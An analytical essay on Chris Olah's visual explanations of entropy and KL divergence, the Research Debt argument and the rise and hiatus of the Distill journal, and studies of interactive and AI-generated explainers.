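Olah says that KL divergence is "like a distance". The comparison correctly suggests that two distributions can be more or less alike, but a true distance is the same in both directions, and in his example the KL divergence is 0.625 in one direction and 0.5 in the other. He stresses that cross-entropy isn't symmetric, but never says outright that KL divergence isn't symmetric either.

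He then turns to machine learning and asks how much better it would be for a program to give a picture of a dog an 85% chance of being a dog rather than 80%. He doesn't work out the answer, but readers already have the formula. The cross-entropy is log₂(1/0.80), or 0.32 bits, at 80% and 0.23 bits at 85%. A program that gave the right answer a 1% chance would score 6.6 bits, so cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

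Cross-entropy matters more now than it did in 2015, because developers pre-train language models to reduce it. 3Blue1Brown's *Reinventing Entropy* notes that this takes one line of code, and that the interesting question is why it is a principled choice. Olah says that cross-entropy is sometimes exactly what people care about but is more often a convenient proxy. In a footnote he admits that the lack of a better reason for using it troubled him, and that John Kelly's analysis of gambling didn't completely convince him. Kelly's argument leads to entropy only if the gambler keeps staking all the winnings.

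### What the pictures can't do

At the start of the essay, Olah promises that many core ideas of information theory can be explained "completely visually". He comes close to keeping that promise with the rectangles for average length and with the overlapping bars for two variables, such as the weather and what he is wearing. Each bar stands for the information in one variable, and the overlap is the information they share, called mutual information. Readers can see from the bars that the information in both variables together equals the information in the weather plus whatever the clothing adds.

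But the logarithm in the formula for entropy comes from algebra, and the proof about the budget depends on comparing rates of change. The bars also don't replace calculation. Olah says the weather "strongly implies" his clothing. By his figures, it rains 25% of the time, and he wears a coat on 75% of rainy days and 25% of sunny ones. Telling his mother what he is wearing takes 0.95 bits on average, or 0.81 if she already knows the weather, so knowing the weather shortens the message by only about 15%.

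The bars can fail with three variables. For example, when two fair coins are flipped, the three variables could be the result of each flip and whether the results match. Any two of these variables share no information, but together they determine the third. For the sizes to add up correctly, the region where all three overlap would need a size of −1 bit. Olah uses the bars only for two variables, where they work, but he doesn't warn readers about extending them to three.

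Olah's notation is another mixed case. The usual symbol for cross-entropy is H(p, q), where p is the source of the messages and q is the distribution the code was designed for. Olah calls this horrible because the same symbol can mean the joint entropy of two variables, and because it looks symmetric. He writes H_q(p) instead, with the code as a subscript. This is clearer within the essay, but it reverses the order of the letters. He uses the same style for KL divergence, where the objection is weaker because the usual symbol, D(p‖q), doesn't look symmetric. He says in a footnote that his version is nonstandard but doesn't give the standard one there, so readers who go on to a textbook have to translate the notation themselves.

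3Blue1Brown's *But what is cross-entropy?*, which introduces a July 2026 video lesson by Grant Sanderson, describes the same route from compression to machine learning. *A Visual Introduction to Information Theory* also uses Bob's four probabilities, applying them to coloured marbles, but keeps the standard symbols. It then covers sending messages over noisy channels, a major part of the subject that Olah leaves out.

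## Research debt, the journal Distill and later criticism

On 20 March 2017, Olah announced on his blog that he would stop writing about deep learning there. He was at his best when explaining and digesting other people's discoveries, but in a field called research, he found it hard not to feel that this work was secondary. About a year earlier, that worry had become acute, and his work often felt illegitimate to him. He responded, at first only in his head, with the idea of research debt. When researchers rush out discoveries without explaining them, a field becomes noisy and tiring to follow, so explaining them is necessary work.

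Olah was moving to Distill, an online journal he edited with Shan Carter, a colleague at Google Brain. He hoped a journal would get universities to count explanations as academic work. He also thought it would suit joint projects better, because most of the credit for work on a personal blog goes to its owner. And he wanted some distance from his blog, which was so prominent that he felt uneasy using it to write about other subjects, such as animal welfare.

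The idea of research debt began as Olah's defence of his own job, which is a reason to check it carefully but not to reject it.

### The argument

Two days later, Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, compared learning a field to climbing a mountain that every generation of researchers makes taller. Researchers take pride in the climb, but Olah and Carter think it could be far easier if people built paths. The name comes from technical debt, the programmers' term for the later cost of writing code in a hurry. Research debt takes four forms:

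- Poor exposition: nobody has explained an important idea well.
- Undigested ideas: an idea is still in its rough first form, without good analogies or language.
- Bad abstractions and notation: a field is stuck with an early convention, such as the one that makes the charge of an electron negative.
- Noise: there are so many papers, each hard to read, that researchers can't tell which ones deserve attention.

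Olah's essays deal mainly with poor exposition, although his own symbol for cross-entropy was an attempt to repair bad notation.

Olah and Carter call the remedy for research debt distillation. They argue that it is more than polish, because a good explanation often transforms the idea, and this can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. A field therefore can't leave distillation to less skilled people or expect a single textbook author to do it for every idea.

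Distill (2018), the journal's report on its first year, gives the example of Gabriel Goh, who wrote an article on momentum, a method that speeds up training by carrying part of each step into the next. While building an interactive diagram for the article, he discovered a gap in his own understanding, because momentum evened out the differences between parts of the problem in ways he had not expected. This is only one case, and transforming an idea is also risky, because the new version makes new claims that can fail, as Olah's hopes for topology did.

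### What better explanations would save

Olah and Carter use the term interpretive labor for the effort needed to get an idea across. The explainer can do most of this work or leave it to the audience, but the explainer does it once, while every member of the audience has to do it separately. A footnote models a field of *N* people who all try to understand each other. If explaining takes *a* hours and understanding each colleague takes *b* hours, each person spends *a* + *b*(*N* − 1) hours.

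If 50 researchers each spend 10 hours explaining their own work and 2 hours understanding each colleague's, each spends 10 + 2 × 49 = 108 hours in total. If they each spent 20 hours explaining, and this halved the time needed to understand each colleague's work, the total would drop to 20 + 49 = 69 hours. The original 108 hours would then be enough for a field of 89 people. This is why Olah and Carter say that the quality of explanations limits how large a field can grow before its members retreat into specialties. The extra explaining takes each person 10 hours and saves one hour per colleague, so it yields a net saving only in groups of more than 11 people.

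The model also shows why researchers don't make the effort, although Olah and Carter don't work this out. These are the hours that one of the 50 researchers would spend:

| | Others explain in 10 hours | Others explain in 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Explains own work in 10 hours | 108 | 59 |
| Explains own work in 20 hours | 118 | 69 |

The researcher saves 10 hours by explaining hastily, whatever the others do, because the benefit of a careful explanation goes to its readers. If everybody reasons this way, each spends 108 hours instead of 69. Olah and Carter reach much the same conclusion without the arithmetic. They think most good researchers neglect distillation because it isn't worth their while to divert energy from new results.

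The model assumes that all researchers read each other's work. If each researcher followed only eight colleagues, careful explanations would raise each researcher's hours from 26 to 28. The model also assumes that ten more hours of writing reliably halve the reading time, but Olah later observed that experts can make an explanation worse by revising it. The argument is much stronger for one explainer with a large audience, and Olah's average post had more than 100,000 readers.

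There is some evidence that presentation affects how much readers learn from research. In *KnowledgeGain* (2026), participants answered the same questions before and after reading about a piece of research in a professional news article, the original abstract or a social media post. Those who read the news article scored highest afterwards, and those who read the post lowest. These were short texts for the general public, though, whereas Olah and Carter were writing about researchers who need to build on each other's work.

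### Distill's first years

By August 2018, Distill had published 12 papers and had 2.9 million views, or about 240,000 per paper. Its papers averaged 23 citations each. The editors calculated that this would put Distill in the top 2% of journals in a standard index, but conceded that the comparison was somewhat unfair, since it is easier for a journal to publish mostly influential papers when it publishes only a few.

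Distill's editors were volunteers with full research jobs, and they sometimes spent 20 to 80 hours helping with a single article. Some authors still got slow and indecisive reviews.

The Distill prize went worse. Starting in 2018, the journal advertised annual awards of about $10,000 each for clear explanations of machine learning. Olah contributed $25,000 to the $125,000 endowment, and Open Philanthropy gave another $25,000. Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* explains the grant partly by the hope that a culture of fully understanding these systems would make undesirable side effects less likely. The organisers planned to choose winners by the end of February, but in August the editors reported 59 submissions and no award. They had no good way to judge several submissions that were lecture series many hours long, and they admitted to perfectionism. They promised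 to try to decide by Thanksgiving, but the prize's web page still named no winner in September 2026. It is unclear whether anyone ever received the money.

Critics also doubted the journal's independence. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), the publishing executive Kent Anderson counted 21 Google employees among Distill's 26 authors, and 12 people who had been its editors. The second figure is wrong because Anderson counted author credits, and the 12 credits belong to three people. But a count of articles supports his complaint, since an editor had co-written seven of the ten that Distill had published by then.

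Two months later the editors wrote that they often brought in independent acting editors to handle conflicts of interest, and that they expected the problem to shrink as their team grew. It did shrink, judging by Distill's list of articles, where Olah or Carter is an author of eight of the 12 papers up to August 2018 but only five of the 18 after that, counting each multi-part series as one.

### The hiatus

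In July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year break that might become permanent. Only two later articles appear in its list. Several volunteers had burned out. They had been mentoring authors whose articles they might later have to reject, and the more they helped with an article, the less independently they could judge it. They had also held back several of their own articles that they thought readers would value, because critics saw such articles as a sign of corruption.

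The editors no longer believed two of the assumptions behind the journal. The first was that publication in a journal would win academic credit for explanations and interactive articles. They now thought that open-minded institutions would credit good work wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones would ignore it even in Distill. The second was that authors mainly lacked somewhere to publish. They now saw the obstacles as the effort such articles take and the rare combination of scientific and design skills they require. Olah told 80,000 Hours the same year that even equal credit would not be enough if a tutorial took five times as much work as a paper.

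The editors were in a position to know this, but they gave no figures on how a Distill article affected its author's career. Their standards also made the journal a poor test of the second assumption, because the number of people who write for a journal that requires a hundred hours of work doesn't indicate how many would write if ten were enough.

Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, agrees that effort was a problem, since each article needed a subject specialist, a visualization expert and a web developer. But Oderinwale gives more weight to academic incentives, without which such journals mainly attract researchers outside universities. Oderinwale also proposes a stock of interactive diagrams that authors could cite and embed in their own papers. This could work well for common methods, but new ideas, which concerned Olah and Carter most, have no ready-made diagrams.

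### Whether interactive articles help readers learn

Most of Olah's early figures were static, while Distill encouraged authors to let readers manipulate diagrams. Fred Hohman, who co-wrote a survey of interactive articles for Distill in 2020, told Storybench that interactive techniques moderately increase how much people retain. He and his colleagues were more cautious in the survey, acknowledging that few studies had tested whether such articles work and noting a report from *The New York Times* that only a fraction of its readers use the interactive parts. Similarly, about 3% of Distill readers who viewed articles with links to runnable code opened it, although running code takes more effort than moving a slider.

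Experiments since then have had mixed results. *Transformer Explainer* (2024) randomly assigned beginners to its interactive tool, a blog post or a video about the transformer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that those who used the tool answered conceptual questions more accurately. This result is unfavourable to Olah's usual format, because the blog post consisted of text and static figures. But the tool's developers ran the comparison, and they tested only one blog post, which is a small sample of what good writers can do.

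Lincroft and colleagues compared Transformer Explainer with their own tool, which lets people inspect a language model's internal states and move them from one prompt to another. Of the 32 people who used the new tool, 21 wrote their own prompts, compared with one of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer. The new tool's users also found the work less mentally demanding. The comparison of what the two groups knew afterwards was inconclusive, and the study was too small to show that the tools teach equally well. It does show that counting clicks or prompts is a poor substitute for testing knowledge.

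*Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) compared interactive lessons with static versions of the same content and with no lesson. The interactive lessons improved understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation, but scores on the topic of language models fell. Lincroft and colleagues point out that these scores fell in every group, including the one with no lesson. The interactive format therefore probably didn't cause the drop, but it didn't prevent it. *Paper Plain* (2022) mentions earlier studies of enhanced reading software that found no significant difference in correct answers.

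Interactivity seems to help with some subjects and some tools, but the evidence doesn't show that it is usually worth the effort to build. This matters a great deal if that effort is what exhausted Distill's editors.

### Pictures as evidence

Several of Distill's best-known articles were about interpretability and relied on feature visualization, a technique that adjusts an image until a chosen unit of a network responds strongly to it. The resulting images are striking and can make people feel that they understand a unit better than they do.

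In a 2021 experiment by Judy Borowski and colleagues, participants looked at images made by feature visualization and then judged which of two photographs would activate the same unit more. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But participants who instead saw photographs that strongly activated the unit were right 92% of the time. In 2023, Robert Geirhos and colleagues built networks for which feature visualization produces images unrelated to what the units respond to in ordinary photographs. They also reported that unmodified networks process the artificial images quite differently from natural ones.

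In 2017, Olah and his co-authors had argued that an artificial image should isolate what activates a unit, while a photograph also contains things that merely accompany the cause. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2021 by asking people to predict how covering part of a photograph would change a unit's response. People did no better with the help of artificial images than with natural ones. Artificial images do carry information, as the 82% shows, but people would often learn more from a few well-chosen photographs.

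Lincroft and colleagues cite research on similar problems with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a network. The maps can look much the same whether or not the network has learned anything, and users assume that highlighted regions caused an answer even when the network didn't rely on them. The danger arises when a picture is also the main evidence for what it illustrates. Olah's diagram of an LSTM doesn't have this problem because it illustrates a design that people already know.

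### Explaining as a career

Olah and Carter wrote that aspiring distillers had no career path, few role models and nowhere to learn. Olah had benefited from informal support, but they called it unreliable and hard to build a career on. Keer (2017), in *Research debt, double distilled*, recognised the problem from physics. Keer argued that distillers like to return to the same material repeatedly, so they tend to disappear from an academic system that rewards being first. Keer was more hopeful about small efforts, and suggested that people polish any half-decent notes they have on a badly explained topic and put them online.

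The idea also spread among people who worry about risks from advanced AI. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published a call for more distillers, and others in the same circles recommended distillation as a career. Supporters argue that a young field with few textbooks has a lot of research debt, and that newcomers may be able to explain a result long before they can produce one. Olah and Carter, however, held that distillation takes as much understanding as research, which would rule out many newcomers. By 2021 Olah also thought that people did this work mainly out of passion, and that career incentives could hardly be made strong enough to change that.

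Olah's career is weak evidence for either side, because he had a research job while he wrote most of his essays. Distillation is probably safer for someone who also does research, because the research provides a salary and keeps them close to the ideas that need explaining.

### Explainers written with AI

If effort was the bottleneck, AI that can write text and program diagrams should do much to remove it. In *Demonstrating ViviDoc*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) start from the same diagnosis as Distill's editors, that interactive articles take days or weeks to make and require two kinds of expertise. They had the same AI model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, produce interactive documents on ten topics in two ways. It either wrote the whole document in response to a single request or first wrote a plan of what readers could change, what they would see and what they should notice. In a lesson on π,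 for instance, readers change the radius of a circle and should notice that the circumference divided by the diameter stays the same.

Three experts rated the documents on a five-point scale without knowing how the model had made each one. The planned documents, for which the model had to decide the point of each diagram before programming it, averaged 4.17 for content and 4.00 for interaction. The others averaged 2.07 and 2.40. This difference suggests that programming was only part of the difficulty. But the experts rated the documents by looking at them, and nobody tested whether readers learned anything.

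Judging such material in bulk is also difficult. In *Evaluating Interactivity*, Wang, Wang and Wen (2026) collected 2,497 AI-generated interactive explanations of 127 computer science concepts. In a balanced sample, explanations that did better on automated software tests got lower ratings from people. The team's own method maps what a user can do at each point and compares the map with an ideal one. Its scores correlated well with people's ratings of interactivity in that sample (0.73), but only weakly in a second (0.21). Both this team and Tang's used models well behind the best of late 2026, so their results probably understate what AI can now produce.

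Two other projects tested AI explanations on readers. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people understood research better from interactive AI-written summaries than from static ones written by humans, but all of them read the static summaries first, so practice may account for some of the gain. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) describes a system that translates a written mathematical proof into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Readers can step through the proof and try their own examples, and the system works out each step by running the Lean version instead of having a model generate it. A study with 16 people found potential advantages.

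AI also changes the calculation in Olah and Carter's model because readers can use it too. Suppose an AI assistant cuts the time needed to understand a colleague from two hours to one, and a careful explanation then cuts it to half an hour. Ten extra hours of writing would save the group time overall only if it had more than 21 people, compared with more than 11 without the assistant. But if AI also cuts the extra writing to two hours, careful explanation saves time in any group of more than five.
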